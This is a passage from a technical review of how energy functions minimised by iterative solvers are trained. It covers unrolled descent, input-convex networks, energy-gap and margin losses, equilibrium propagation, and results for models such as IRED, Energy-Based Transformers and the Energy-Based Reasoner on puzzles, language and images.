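| Two steps from 0, loss averaged over both steps with double weight on the second | 4.36 | 8.73 | 6.55 |
| 2 to 10 steps from 0, chosen at random | 3.15 | 6.31 | 4.73 |
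| Two steps, starting from 0 or from 12 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Exact minimiser | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

The table also shows that whatever moves the minimum towards 6 makes the two-step answer worse, because this energy cannot get both right. A flexible energy can do better by becoming steeper on the way to the target, but then there is more to learn.

Random step counts work because they require the gradient to be zero at the target t. If ten steps and eleven steps from the same start both end at t, the eleventh step did not move. A random step size has a similar effect, since a path that relies on one particular step size will miss the target with another. Training then needs enough compute to run the longest searches it draws. In the language test by Gladstone and colleagues, taking more steps improved perplexity by 7.2% with their full recipe but gave no improvement when the number of steps in training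 was fixed, which fits this explanation.

Their recipe also adds random noise to each step, so that training covers more than the direct path to the answer. It also uses a replay buffer, which stores earlier results so that later searches can continue from them. Both have drawbacks. Without the noise, taking more steps improved perplexity by 17.2%, more than twice as much as with it. The noise helped only when the model also generated several candidates and chose the one with the lowest energy, and then only slightly, with an improvement of 18.7% compared with 17.0% without noise.

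Amos and Yarats suggest random step counts and several starting points as remedies, but tested neither. Starting points on both sides of the target work well in the table because the errors cancel. But each additional start requires another search, and it causes trouble when a problem has several right answers. If the training data contain only 3 as the square root of 9, a search that starts at −1 and correctly finds −3 counts as a failure, and training will tend to remove that minimum. Chen and colleagues address this by running several searches at once and training only on the one that comes closest to a valid answer. The other searches continue and may be chosen later. All of them take computing time, and on a maze task with only 1,000 training examples the method did not help.

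A more direct remedy is a loss that rewards convergence. Averaging the loss over the steps may look like one, but the table shows that it can move the minimum the wrong way, because it rewards an early arrival. Chen and colleagues instead measure r, the average relative change in x over the last few steps, and turn it into a score

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ)).

The score p is close to 1 if the search has almost stopped and close to 0 if it is still moving. The threshold δ marks the boundary, and κ sets how sharp it is. Training pushes p towards 1 when the final answer is correct and towards 0 when it is wrong, so that searches stop at correct answers and keep moving elsewhere. Without this loss, accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell by more than half. The method adds settings to tune and needs answers that are clearly right or wrong, which suits Sudoku but not optical flow, where every estimate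 is slightly off.

If a search stops at the desired solution t, this shows only that t is a good local minimum. A lower one may exist in a region that no training search has visited. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024) raises this point about its own training, which fits the gradient so that it leads from a corrupted answer back to the correct one. The paper adds a contrastive loss to make the correct answer the global minimum as well.

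Sampling-based solvers kept the minimum at the desired solution in the regression test, but they need many evaluations. The cross-entropy method computed 1,000 energies per prediction in that test, compared with ten gradients for descent. For a robot control task, Amos and Yarats report that the ordinary cross-entropy method needs 120,000 network evaluations per decision, and they learned a smaller search space to reduce this. Random samples also cover less of the space as x gets more entries, so the approach looks unpromising when x is the size of an image. Unrolling the sampler makes training harder still. *NOVAS* includes a task of dividing money among 20 stocks and a risk-free asset, where training with an unrolled sampler failed, either because the chain of operations was too long or because memory ran out. Backpropagating through only the last round made training possible.

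### Input-convex networks

The remaining option is to rule out false minima through the design of the network. Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced input-convex networks for this purpose in 2017. The layers have the form

z_1 = s(A_0 x + c_0(a)),

z_{i+1} = s(W_i z_i + A_i x + c_i(a)),

and the energy is a weighted sum of the entries of the last layer. The function s must be convex and must never decrease, like ReLU or SoftPlus. The weights in W_i and in the final sum must not be negative. The matrices A_i, which feed x into each layer directly, can have any sign, and the terms c_i(a) can come from any network, because the energy has to be convex only in x.

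The proof goes layer by layer:

1. A_0 x + c_0(a) is linear in x apart from a constant, and applying s to it gives a convex function. So every entry of z_1 is convex in x.
2. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and adding a linear function of x keeps it convex.
3. Applying a convex function that never decreases to a convex function gives another convex function. So every entry of z_2 is convex, and the same argument covers the later layers and the final sum.

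A single negative weight can turn a minimum into a maximum. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has its minimum at 0, but multiplying it by a weight of −1 makes 0 the maximum.

A convex energy can have a flat bottom with many minimisers. Adding a small multiple of ‖x‖² leaves exactly one, which every solver that converges will find from any start. But this doesn't ensure that the minimum is at the desired solution. The energy in the running example is convex, yet its minimum is at 8 after training with two steps. To put the minimum at the desired solution, training also has to run the search to convergence or use implicit differentiation at the true minimum.

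Convexity also limits what the energy can express. If 3 and −3 both minimise a convex energy, then so does every number between them, including 0. The restriction is milder for problems with a single answer, since the quadratic energy around a direct network's output is convex in x, but the minimiser of that energy is the network's output, so no search is needed. When an energy does require a search, prohibiting negative weights can be a serious obstacle, as it was for Belanger and colleagues on depth images.

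## Can an objective be trained without differentiating through the solver?

It can, if training compares the energies of two points and ignores how the solver got there. When the desired solution t minimises the objective, its energy equals the lowest energy of all. The difference between the two,

G(θ) = E_θ(t,a) − min_x E_θ(x,a),

is therefore zero if t is a minimiser and positive otherwise. Training can lower this energy gap in place of the outer loss. The literature calls it the generalised perceptron loss.

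### Two first derivatives

A change in θ affects the lowest energy in two ways: it changes the energy at x*, and it moves x*. By the chain rule,

d/dθ min_x E_θ(x,a) = ∇_θ E_θ(x*,a) + (dx*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_x E_θ(x*,a).

The last factor is zero, because the slope in x vanishes at a minimum, so the movement of x* drops out. This is the envelope theorem. The gradient of the gap is then

∇_θ G = ∇_θ E_θ(t,a) − ∇_θ E_θ(x*,a).

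Each update runs the solver once to find a minimum x*, then makes two ordinary backward passes through the network, one at the desired solution t and one at x*. The update lowers the energy at t and raises it at x*. Training doesn't require storing the solver's steps or solving a linear system, and the solver can be any program that finds a minimum.

In the running example, E = ½(x − θa)² with a = 2 and t = 6. The derivative of E with respect to θ is −2(x − 2θ), which at θ = 1 is −8 at t and 0 at x* = 2. The gradient of the gap is therefore −8, the same as implicit differentiation gives. They agree because the gap here is ½(6 − 2θ)², which happens to equal the outer loss. Doubling the energy would double the gap but leave the outer loss unchanged.

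The theorem applies only if the solver finds the global minimum. If the solver stops at a local minimum where the objective is higher than at t, the computed gap is negative. Training can then keep lowering the gap by raising the objective at that local minimum, which was already worse than t.

### Collapse and margins

An energy that is the same everywhere also has a gap of zero, because every x minimises it. Researchers call this failure "collapse". If we multiply the energy in the running example by a weight s, the gap becomes s · ½(6 − 2θ)², which training can lower by moving θ towards 3 or by shrinking s towards 0. If no θ fits every training pair, only s = 0 brings the total gap to zero. A deep network can flatten its output in many ways.

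Margin losses prevent collapse by demanding that wrong answers have higher energy than t. Structured margin training uses

max_x [ Δ(x,t) − (E_θ(x,a) − E_θ(t,a)) ],

where Δ(x,t) is the required difference in energy and grows with the error in x. The loss is zero only if every x meets its requirement. A constant energy fails, because it gives a loss equal to the largest Δ.

With Δ = ½(x − 6)² and the energy ½c(x − 2)², the energy's minimum is 4 away from t. At c = 2, the worst violation is at x = −2, on the opposite side of the minimum from t, and the loss is 32. As c falls from 2 towards 1, the loss grows without limit, so flattening the energy no longer reduces it.

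Margin training can fail when its search misses the worst violation. Suppose the target t = 3 lies in a valley with energy 0, and a wrong answer at −3 lies in another valley with energy −1. With Δ = ½(x − 3)², the energy at −3 should be at least 18, so the true loss is at least 19. A search that starts at 1 may find only the valley around 3, where every point meets its requirement. The computed loss and its gradient are then zero, so training doesn't remove the deeper valley. Belanger and colleagues' results on depth images are consistent with this, since margin training did worse than unrolling only on the deep-network energy.

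### Upper bounds for convex energies

Geiping and Moeller (2019), in *Parametric Majorization for Data-Driven Energy Minimization Methods*, worked out when lowering the energy gap is sure to lower the outer loss. Suppose the curvature of E is at least m in every direction. Then

E_θ(t,a) − E_θ(x*,a) ≥ (m/2) ‖t − x*‖².

With m = 1, the right-hand side is the outer loss ½‖x* − t‖², so the gap is an upper bound on that loss, or a majoriser. If training reduces the gap to 0.01, the outer loss is at most 0.01. The energy also can't collapse, because its curvature never falls below 1. Many image energies already meet this condition because they contain the term ½‖x − a‖², which keeps the result close to the noisy image a.

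A cruder bound needs no search. The gap is at most ‖∇_x E_θ(t,a)‖²/(2m), so training can penalise the slope at t. Its crudeness depends on how uneven the curvature is. Suppose E has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another, and x* is off by 1 in both. The outer loss is 1, the gap is 50.5 and the slope penalty is 5,000.5. Both bounds hold, but almost all of each bound's value comes from the steep direction, which accounts for only half of the outer loss.

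The condition on the curvature matters in practice. Geiping and Moeller give the example (θx − a)², an energy for learning a scale factor between x and a. Penalising its slope at the desired solution t leads to θ = 0, which removes x from the energy. Rewriting the energy as (x − a/θ)² fixes its curvature, and the same penalty then gives the right factor.

The method uses convex duality to rewrite the gap's inner problem as a minimisation over an auxiliary variable. Training can then adjust the weights and auxiliary variables together, without first solving the inner problem. If the energy has too few weights to fit the training solutions well, the bound is loose, so the method repeats the procedure around the current solutions. An ideal version of this iteration never increases the outer loss, but the computable version uses a further upper bound and can increase it, so the method shrinks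 the step whenever the loss rises.

In a test on removing noise from photographs, one round of the procedure with 48 learned filters of 7 by 7 pixels reached 27.41 dB, the same score as total variation, a hand-written regulariser with a tuned weight. Repeating the procedure raised the score to 28.03 dB, so the whole gain over total variation came from the repetition.

Training took about three minutes in total. An earlier convex model of similar accuracy, trained by implicit differentiation, took 24 hours with the same number and size of filters. With 96 filters of 9 by 9 pixels, the earlier model took 20 days and the new method took less than two and a half minutes. Newer hardware explains some of the difference, but it hardly explains why the larger filters increased the earlier model's training time twentyfold without increasing the new method's.

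In a second test, on computed tomography, a network added a learned correction to a standard energy. Training with the slope penalty raised the score from 23.9 to 25.8 dB, but this was measured on only one artificial image.

### Sampling instead of a single minimum

Robots often estimate their position with solvers that have no usable derivative. One of them, iSAM2, reuses parts of earlier calculations and decides as it goes which parts to redo. Sodhi, Dexheimer and colleagues (2021), in *LEO*, trained energies for this solver by turning them into probabilities:

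P_θ(x|a) = exp(−E_θ(x,a)/T) / Z_θ(a),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the temperature T controls how far they spread. Training maximises the probability of the desired solution. Up to the factor 1/T, the gradient of this loss is

∇_θ E_θ(t,a) − average of ∇_θ E_θ(x,a) over samples x from P_θ.

This is the gradient of the energy gap with samples in place of x*. As T approaches zero, all samples fall on the minimum and the two gradients coincide. At higher temperatures the samples prevent collapse, because a flat energy spreads its probability over all answers and assigns little to t. For the energy ½c(x − m)² at T = 1, the best c is 1 divided by the mean squared distance between m and t, so the energy also encodes how reliable its answer is. If m typically misses t by 0.1, training settles on c = 100.

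Drawing exact samples takes too long for a trajectory of 300 positions, which has 900 numbers. Sodhi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run iSAM2 to find the minimum.
2. Take the curvature that the solver has already estimated there, and build a normal distribution that is narrow where the energy is steep.
3. Draw samples from it and average their parameter derivatives.
4. Subtract this average from the derivative at the true trajectory, and update the weights.

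Training converged similarly with an exact sampler, but that sampler took about a hundred times as long as the approximation. However, the approximation covers only the region around the minimum that iSAM2 found, so it can miss a deep minimum elsewhere, as a margin search can.

The team first simulated a robot that combines satellite positioning with measurements of its own movement. The weights determine how much each sensor counts. Training gave lower tracking errors than a recurrent network and two methods that search over the weights without gradients, and it ran the solver fewer times. The advantage was larger when the sensors' reliability changed between indoors and outdoors, which requires more weights. In a second task, a real robot pushed objects and tracked them by touch. The learned objective beat several hand-tuned settings, but each object had only five test trajectories.

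The comparison with unrolling covered only the a·sin(a) test. Unrolling again put the minima in the wrong places, whether it used gradient descent or Gauss-Newton steps. The learned energy landscape also depended on the starting guess. When the search started at the true answer, the energy only had to keep it there. Training with samples gave a single valley around the curve from either starting guess.

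### Iterative reasoning through energy diffusion

Sampling and margin methods both still run a search during training. IRED, the method introduced in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, mostly avoids this search. It trains the energy function so that following its gradient leads from a corrupted answer back to the correct one. IRED was designed to improve on IREM, which is slow and unstable to train because it unrolls its solver.

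One network represents ten energy landscapes, from smooth to sharp, and takes the landscape's number k as an extra input. Each landscape has a noise level σ_k. To train it, the program mixes the desired solution with random noise ε,

x̃ = √(1 − σ_k²) t + σ_k ε,

and lowers the denoising loss

‖∇_x E_θ(x̃,a,k) − ε‖².

The gradient at x̃ should equal the noise, so that a step against the gradient removes some of it. If each problem has one answer, the ideal energy is quadratic, with its minimum at √(1 − σ_k²) t and a curvature of 1/σ_k. The curvature is 1 at σ_k = 1 and 10 at σ_k = 0.1, so the landscapes sharpen as the noise falls. A constant energy has zero gradient everywhere, so its gradient cannot match the noise. Because the loss contains a gradient in x, the update uses mixed second derivatives, but only at one point.

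For the contrastive loss, which is meant to make t the global minimum, the program corrupts t into a wrong answer t⁻, adds the same noise to both, and compares their energies E⁺ and E⁻:

−log [ exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻)) ].

The loss is 0.69 when the right and wrong answers have equal energy, and 0.05 when the wrong answer's energy is 3 units higher. For the matrix tasks, the program also takes two gradient steps to lower the energy of each corrupted answer, because the network learns little from easy wrong answers.

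To solve a new problem, the program starts with a candidate solution of pure noise on the smoothest landscape. It takes a fixed number of gradient steps there, keeps only those that lower the energy, rescales the result and passes it to the next landscape. Steps on the smooth landscapes move the candidate into the right region before steps on the sharper ones refine its details. Using more than ten landscapes brought no improvement.

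The table gives results on problems like those in training and then on harder ones. The harder Sudoku puzzles have 17 to 34 given digits, compared with 31 to 42 in training. The harder graphs have 18 nodes instead of 12 for connectivity, and 25 instead of 15 for path finding. The matrices are 20 by 20, and their scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Best other baseline | Diffusion model | IREM | IRED |
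|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.8% / 28.6% | 66.1% / 10.3% | 93.5% / 24.6% | 99.4% / 62.1% |
| Which nodes are connected | – | 61.6% / 61.3% | 94.3% / 89.8% | 99.1% / 93.8% |
| First step of a shortest path | – | 45.2% / 46.9% | 90.4% / 88.4% | 92.6% / 91.9% |
| Matrix addition | 0.0111 / 0.3446 | 0.0071 / 0.5931 | 0.0003 / 0.0021 | 0.0002 / 0.0020 |
| Matrix completion | 0.0203 / 0.2637 | 0.0219 / 0.2142 | 0.0183 / 0.2074 | 0.0174 / 0.2054 |
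| Matrix inverse | 0.0109 / 0.2123 | 0.0115 / 0.2132 | 0.0108 / 0.2083 | 0.0095 / 0.2063 |

The result on harder Sudoku is the most impressive. The best other baseline there, a recurrent relational network in which the cells of the board exchange messages, does slightly better on ordinary puzzles but solves less than half as many hard ones. SAT-Net, which has a logic solver built in as a layer, reaches 98.3% on ordinary puzzles but only 3.2% on hard ones.

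The matrix results are much closer, with IRED's error about 1% below IREM's on harder completions and inverses. The path-finding score is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it measures only whether the first step leads closer to the goal.

Removing parts of the method one at a time shows where the gains come from. All figures are for the harder problems.

| Version | Sudoku | First step of a path | Matrix inverse |
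|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy diffusion steps, no contrastive loss | 35.0% | 80.4% | 0.2223 |
| One gradient step per landscape | 45.1% | 79.1% | 0.2135 |
| Several gradient steps per landscape | 59.7% | 87.9% | 0.2113 |
| Several steps and the contrastive loss | 62.1% | 91.9% | 0.2063 |

On Sudoku and path finding, most of the improvement comes from taking several steps per landscape. The contrastive loss adds 2.4 points on Sudoku and 4 on path finding. Every version uses all ten landscapes, so the table doesn't show how much worse a single landscape would be.

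The contrastive loss also can't guarantee that the correct answer has the lowest energy. In some of the failures on Sudoku, the network gives an invalid board a lower energy than the correct one. Training compares the correct answer only with the corrupted answers that the program generates.

### Equilibrium propagation

The methods so far replace the outer loss with something easier. Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, recovers the gradient of the outer loss itself from first derivatives. It lets the solver settle twice: once on E alone, and once on E plus a small pull towards the desired solution,

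F(x,θ,β) = E_θ(x,a) + β L(x,t).

Let x_β be the minimiser of F, so that x_0 = x*, and let V(θ,β) be the value of F there. The envelope theorem applies to both θ and β:

∂V/∂β = L(x_β,t) and ∇_θ V = ∇_θ E_θ(x_β,a).

Differentiating V first by β and then by θ gives the same result as the other way round. Therefore

∇_θ L(x_β,t) = d/dβ ∇_θ E_θ(x_β,a),

where the left-hand side includes the effect of θ on x_β. At β = 0 this is the outer gradient, and the program can estimate it from two points:

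∇_θ L(x*,t) ≈ [∇_θ E_θ(x_β,a) − ∇_θ E_θ(x*,a)] / β.

The estimate becomes exact as β approaches zero if the conditions for implicit differentiation hold and L has continuous second derivatives. Both searches must also reach their minimum exactly, and x_β must stay in the same valley as x*.

In the running example at θ = 1, x_β = (2 + 6β)/(1 + β), and the estimate is −8/(1 + β). It is −4 at β = 1 and −7.27 at β = 0.1, and it tends to −8 as β approaches 0. Comparing a pull towards t (β = 0.1) with an equal pull away from it (β = −0.1) is more accurate, giving −8.08.

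A tiny β is risky because the estimate divides any error in the two searches by β. Zucchet and Sacramento give a bound for this trade-off. If the two end points are off by δ and δ′, the error at the best β grows like √(δ + δ′) for small errors, while the error of implicit differentiation grows like δ + δ′. Searches accurate to 0.0001 could leave an error of around 0.01, depending on the constants. They recommend conjugate gradients when the search can get close to a minimum. Equilibrium propagation works better when the Hessian is ill-conditioned, since the second search still returns a point and the estimate stays finite.

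It also suits physical systems that settle into a low-energy state on their own, such as some analog circuits, because the same circuit can perform both phases. Such circuits would usually work alongside digital parts, so *Towards training digitally-tied analog blocks via hybrid gradient computation* (Nest and Ernoult, 2024) combines the method with ordinary backpropagation. Its model alternates between standard network layers and small blocks that settle to an energy minimum. An error signal from the next layer supplies the small pull on each block. Backpropagation then carries the result through the standard layers to the previous block.

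They tested the model in simulation on ImageNet32, a set of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted into 1,000 classes. The model's first guess was right for 46.0% of the test images. The best earlier result with equilibrium propagation was 36.5%, and the same model trained by implicit differentiation reached 45.5%. Training took 46 hours, compared with 40 for implicit differentiation.

The comparison with implicit differentiation is good evidence that the estimated gradients are accurate enough to train with. It is weaker evidence about deep energies, because each block held only two layers and most of the model's depth came from chaining the blocks. With one layer per block, the whole model would be an ordinary network. On the smaller CIFAR-10 data set, Nest and Ernoult also trained six layers as a single block, which reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for three blocks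 of two layers.

### Penalty methods

A bilevel problem requires x to minimise E. Another way to write this requirement is that the energy of x must not exceed the lowest energy. Penalty methods allow x to break the rule at a price λ:

min over θ and x of L(x,t) + λ [E_θ(x,a) − min_y E_θ(y,a)].

Each training step then uses only first derivatives:

1. Move y down the slope of E, so that it follows the minimiser.
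2. Move x down the slope of L + λE, which leads to a compromise between the minimiser and t.
3. Change θ against the gradient λ[∇_θ E_θ(x,a) − ∇_θ E_θ(y,a)].
4. Raise λ as training proceeds.

Once both searches have converged, this gradient is the two-point estimate of equilibrium propagation with β = 1/λ. The energy gap belongs to the same family, because when λ is very small, x moves to t and the penalised loss becomes λ times the gap. The penalised loss becomes the outer loss when λ is very large.

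What happens in between is less obvious. For an energy ½h(x − m)² with curvature h, the penalised loss is

½(t − m)² · λh/(1 + λh).

The last factor should be 1. With λ = 100 it is 0.99 at a curvature of 1, but only 0.5 at a curvature of 0.01. Training can therefore almost halve the loss by flattening the energy, without moving the minimum closer to t. This mild form of collapse disappears only as λ grows, but a large λ also multiplies the errors of the two searches, as a small β does. A deep energy adds the problem described at the start of this section, where the penalty turns into a reward if y sits in a higher valley than x.

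### The price of leaving out the solver

If some choice of weights gives the energy a sharp minimum at every desired solution, the choice between most of these losses hardly matters, because they all reach zero at those weights. When no such weights exist, the loss determines which errors remain after training, and the outer loss compares those errors by their effect on the final score.

Like implicit differentiation, all the methods also lose the ability to train the starting guess and the step size, and they can't exploit a search that stops early. In return, the weights have less reason to compensate for an unfinished search by moving the minimum past the desired solution. Each method has its own cost as well:

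| Method | What it gives up compared with the outer loss |
|---|---|
| Energy gap | Protection against collapse; the energy's own curvature decides which errors count most |
| Margin loss | Training on the answers that the solver will return in use, since it looks for the worst violations |
| Upper bounds | Energies with several minima, and a close match to the outer loss when the curvature is uneven |
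| Sampling | A direct measure of the final error, since it maximises a probability, usually an approximate one |
| IRED | Any check of where the full search ends, because training sees only spoiled copies of right answers |
| Equilibrium propagation | Short searches, because both phases have to settle, and an exact gradient at any usable β |
| Penalty methods | An unbiased objective at any finite λ, and the freedom to run only one search |

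## How well does the approach perform, and does longer solving help?

Learned objectives have done best on puzzles and similar reasoning problems, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In language modelling they beat ordinary networks on some measures but need several times as much computation.

### Problems larger than those in training

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, motivated IREM with an argument from complexity theory. The 3-SAT problem is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that every rule is satisfied, where each rule requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value. Counting the rules that an assignment breaks takes little time, so a small network can represent an energy equal to that count. Finding an assignment that breaks none takes exponential time in the worst case,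 under a standard assumption, so a network would have to be exponentially large to solve every such problem in one pass.

The argument concerns only the size of the network. The search still has to find the minimum, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that in principle this takes about as much computation. Experiments have to show whether gradient descent can find it in a reasonable time.

IREM was trained with five descent steps from random noise on graphs of two to ten nodes, then tested on graphs of up to 15 nodes. The comparison networks had roughly the same number of weights. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

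| Task | IREM, same size | Best other network, same size | IREM, larger | Best other network, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the value of every edge | 0.0019 | 0.3015 | 0.0019 | 0.3113 |
| Which nodes are connected | 0.1424 | 0.1794 | 0.2171 | 0.2766 |
| Lengths of shortest paths | 0.0274 | 0.1233 | 0.0464 | 0.1083 |

The shortest-path result is the most convincing, with less than half the error of the best rival on larger graphs. The copying result mainly shows that the rivals were weak, since they failed at a task that only required returning numbers from their input. Du and colleagues attribute this failure to the small hidden layers. On the matrix tasks in the IRED comparison above, IREM's lead over earlier networks was large only for addition.

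Trained operations can also be chained, with each one using the previous result. After ten additions in a row, IREM's error was 0.042, compared with 0.459 for the best of the other networks.

On the shortest-path task, adding a replay buffer during training cut the error from 0.0491 to 0.0287. Backpropagating through only the last of the five steps then lowered it slightly, to 0.0274, while using about a third of the memory.

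Du and colleagues report that IREM gained little when the answer had few entries and that it struggled with discrete answers. The second is a serious limitation, because many reasoning problems have discrete answers.

### Language and images

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most use a transformer, a network in which each position in the text can use information from other positions. An ordinary transformer outputs a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens in a single pass. The Energy-Based Transformer (EBT), which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in July 2025, takes a candidate list of probabilities as part of its input and outputs that list's energy. The outer loss compares the list that the descent reaches with the real next token.

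Transformers learn from every position in a text at once, which is harder to arrange for an EBT. The network must evaluate each candidate using the candidate itself and the real tokens before it, but not the real token that the candidate is meant to predict. It therefore processes the real tokens and the candidates together, which doubles its input length.

Because of this doubling and the second derivatives, training needs much more computation. For each token and weight, a forward pass takes about 2 operations, a backward pass takes 4, and going back through the gradient takes another 4. The double length doubles this total from 10 to 20 operations per solver step, compared with 6 for an ordinary transformer. With two solver steps, training takes about 6.7 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer on the same text.

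Gladstone and colleagues' main claim is that EBTs have an up to 35% higher scaling rate than Transformer++, a standard design they took from the Llama 2 language model. The scaling rate is how steeply the error falls as training receives more of some resource. They tested scaling with data and batch size on a tiny model with 6 million weights, not counting the embeddings that represent the tokens. A larger test of data scaling, with 49 million weights, also gave a rate up to 35% higher. The advantage was only slight when they increased the number of weights or the amount of computation.

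The EBT can have a higher scaling rate than the transformer and still lag behind it. *Transformers Energized*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimates that EBTs needed about ten times as much computation as transformers to reach the same perplexity, and that they improved 3% faster as computation grew. If both trends continued unchanged, EBTs would catch up only after computation had grown by a factor of about 10³⁴. If they improved 35% faster, computation would still have to grow by a factor of several thousand.

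The case for EBTs is therefore stronger when training text is scarce than when computation is. But in the main comparison on the same text, the EBT had a slightly worse perplexity, 33.4 against 31.4. It did better on three of four test sets that differ from the training text, including primary-school maths problems (43.3 against 49.6). This suggests that the EBT generalises better, although the evidence comes from one pair of small models.

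Most of the scaling tests also used different models from the tests of extra computation at test time. For those scaling tests, Gladstone and colleagues blocked gradients between solver steps and left out the random step sizes, the noise and the replay buffer. Getting both advantages in one model requires the version that includes these measures, which starts with a higher error and improves at a similar or slightly higher rate.

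Rudraraju (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers*, found no independent replication of the 35% figure as of May 2026. The largest experiment took about 1,300 hours of computing on A100 graphics cards, and the models had at most 800 million weights. The team estimates that modern language models are about 1,000 times larger and train on about 1,000 times as much data, so predictions for that scale extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Training also became unstable with more than two or three solver steps.

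EBTs perform poorly when one input has many right answers. In small tests with image captions such as "giraffe with a long neck", they produced blurred pictures. Gladstone and colleagues suspect that training merges the valleys around many suitable images into one valley around their average. The same problem occurred in a simpler case, with the two square roots of 9.

EBTs did better at removing noise from images. With twice as much noise as in training, an EBT scored 23.3 dB with three passes, against 19.6 dB for a diffusion transformer with 300. However, the EBT was trained to minimise the squared error that this score measures, while a diffusion model is trained to produce plausible images, which can have a larger squared error. A direct network trained on squared error would have been a better comparison.

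Gladstone and colleagues trained through the solver partly because they expected contrastive training to need too many wrong examples when x has many entries. A later paper, *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026), casts doubt on this reason. It trains a single energy contrastively on 256 by 256 pixel photographs, and the model's own sampler generates all the wrong examples.

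### Descent on a hidden state

Chen and colleagues avoid descending on discrete answers by running the search on a hidden state and decoding it afterwards. Their Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR) solves a Sudoku puzzle as follows:

1. Fill the hidden state with random numbers, 256 for each of the 81 cells.
2. Add a little noise.
3. Feed the hidden state and the puzzle to a small transformer, which computes one number per cell. Their sum is the energy.
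4. Take a gradient descent step on the hidden state, and rescale each cell's numbers to a standard size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. After each round of 21 steps, stop if the slope of the energy is nearly zero.
6. Use a linear layer to turn each cell's numbers into a digit.

In this report's notation, x is now the hidden state and the outer loss is L(D(x),t), where D is the linear layer. The search space is continuous even though the answer is discrete. But the energy no longer scores answers directly, so to rate an answer from another source, we would first have to find a hidden state for it.

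Training on Sudoku runs for up to four rounds and updates the weights after each one. Each later round continues from the hidden state the previous one ended with. The outer loss compares the decoded digits with the solution at each of the last seven steps of a round, and gradients go back through only those steps. Training also includes the convergence loss described earlier.

Other puzzles have several valid answers. In the N-Queens problem, the task is to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, with some queens already in place. To avoid penalising valid answers that differ from the stored solution, Chen and colleagues match searches to solutions:

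1. Run two searches on the same problem.
2. Select the one whose decoded answer is closest to the stored solution.
3. Compare it with the other valid solutions of that problem in the training batch.
4. Train it towards the closest of them.

Each solution serves as a target only once until searches have used three quarters of the solutions, to keep the searches from all converging on the same one.

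The next table compares the results with the best earlier ones, all of which come from recurrent models without an energy. Coverage is the share of valid solutions that 20 searches find.

| Test | EBR | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, one search | 99.4% | 97.9% (Looped Flows) |
| Sudoku-Extreme, several searches | 99.9% with 5 | 99.8% with 128 (EqR) |
| Maze-Hard, one search | 87.4% | about 87% |
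| 10×10 N-Queens, one search | 99.5% | 89.7% (GRAM) |
| 10×10 N-Queens, coverage | 92.0% | 57.5% (GRAM) |
| Colouring ten-node graphs, coverage | 54.5% | 51.3% (GRAM) |

For Sudoku and mazes, the EBR has 1.8 million weights, compared with 5 to 10 million for the earlier models. For the other puzzles, it has 7.1 million. Training on Sudoku took three hours on a single graphics card.

The N-Queens coverage is the clearest advance. GRAM's scoring program counts only the first 20 solutions on its list, but the EBR still reaches 89.3% under that rule. On graph colouring, the score in the table can't exceed 63.9%, because it is measured against more solutions than 20 searches could find. With this flaw corrected, the EBR's coverage is 85.3%.

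The maze result is not a clear improvement, because the gap is smaller than the spread between training runs. The test counts only the labelled path as correct, even when other paths are equally short. Accuracy rises from 87.4% to 94.1% if any shortest path counts, so more than half of the apparent errors are shortest paths.

The maze experiments also revealed a fault in the energy. When the network could assign negative numbers to cells, it did so for cells on the path, so a longer detour could have a lower energy than the shortest path. Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every cell's number to be positive, but the fix relied on human knowledge of what counts as a good path.

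All four tests are puzzles with exact rules. Chen and colleagues expanded the Sudoku training set from 1,000 puzzles to about a million by making 1,000 altered but still valid versions of each. They did not add altered mazes to the maze training set, which may explain the modest result on mazes, but they did not test this by varying the amount of data.

Each update also takes more computation than in a recurrent model without an energy, because it requires second derivatives. The team wrote custom graphics-card programs to speed this up. Over a full training run, the EBR used 15% less computation than GRAM on Sudoku but 1.2 to 3.7 times as much on N-Queens and graph colouring, mostly because it runs several searches per problem. It is not yet known whether the method works for language or for planning in less orderly settings.

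### What the energy contributes

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the Sudoku model at a time and trained each version once. All of these versions use a single search per puzzle during training.

| Version | One search | Best of five by energy or stopping signal |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |
| Learned stopping signal instead of the convergence loss | 92.42% | 95.56% |
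| Learned update instead of energy descent | 60.05% | 76.59% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% | 63.12% |

The drop to 60.05% comes from changing only the update rule, in a set-up that the team developed for energy descent. Recurrent models without an energy do far better in their own set-ups, reaching between 87% and 98%. Unlike the version that scored 60.05%, one of these models, TRM, has a learned stopping signal and two hidden states, one of which serves as a scratchpad.

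Removing the convergence loss hurt performance more than removing the energy. The energy model scored 92.4% when a learned stopping signal replaced this loss, which is in the middle of the range for models without an energy, so much of its lead seems to depend on the convergence loss. The loss is not enough by itself, since the 60% version kept the same training set-up. A better test of the energy would add the convergence loss to a strong recurrent model and tune the two together.

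Matching searches to solutions was just as important on N-Queens. Without it, the energy model solved only 65.4% of the 8×8 boards with one search, slightly below TRM's 66.8%. GRAM reached 99.5% without any energy. Choosing the better of two searches raised the energy model to 72.2%, and matching it to the closest valid solution raised it to 100%. With only two known solutions per training problem, accuracy was still 90.7%. On this puzzle, then, letting training accept more than one right answer mattered more than using an energy.

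### More steps or more searches

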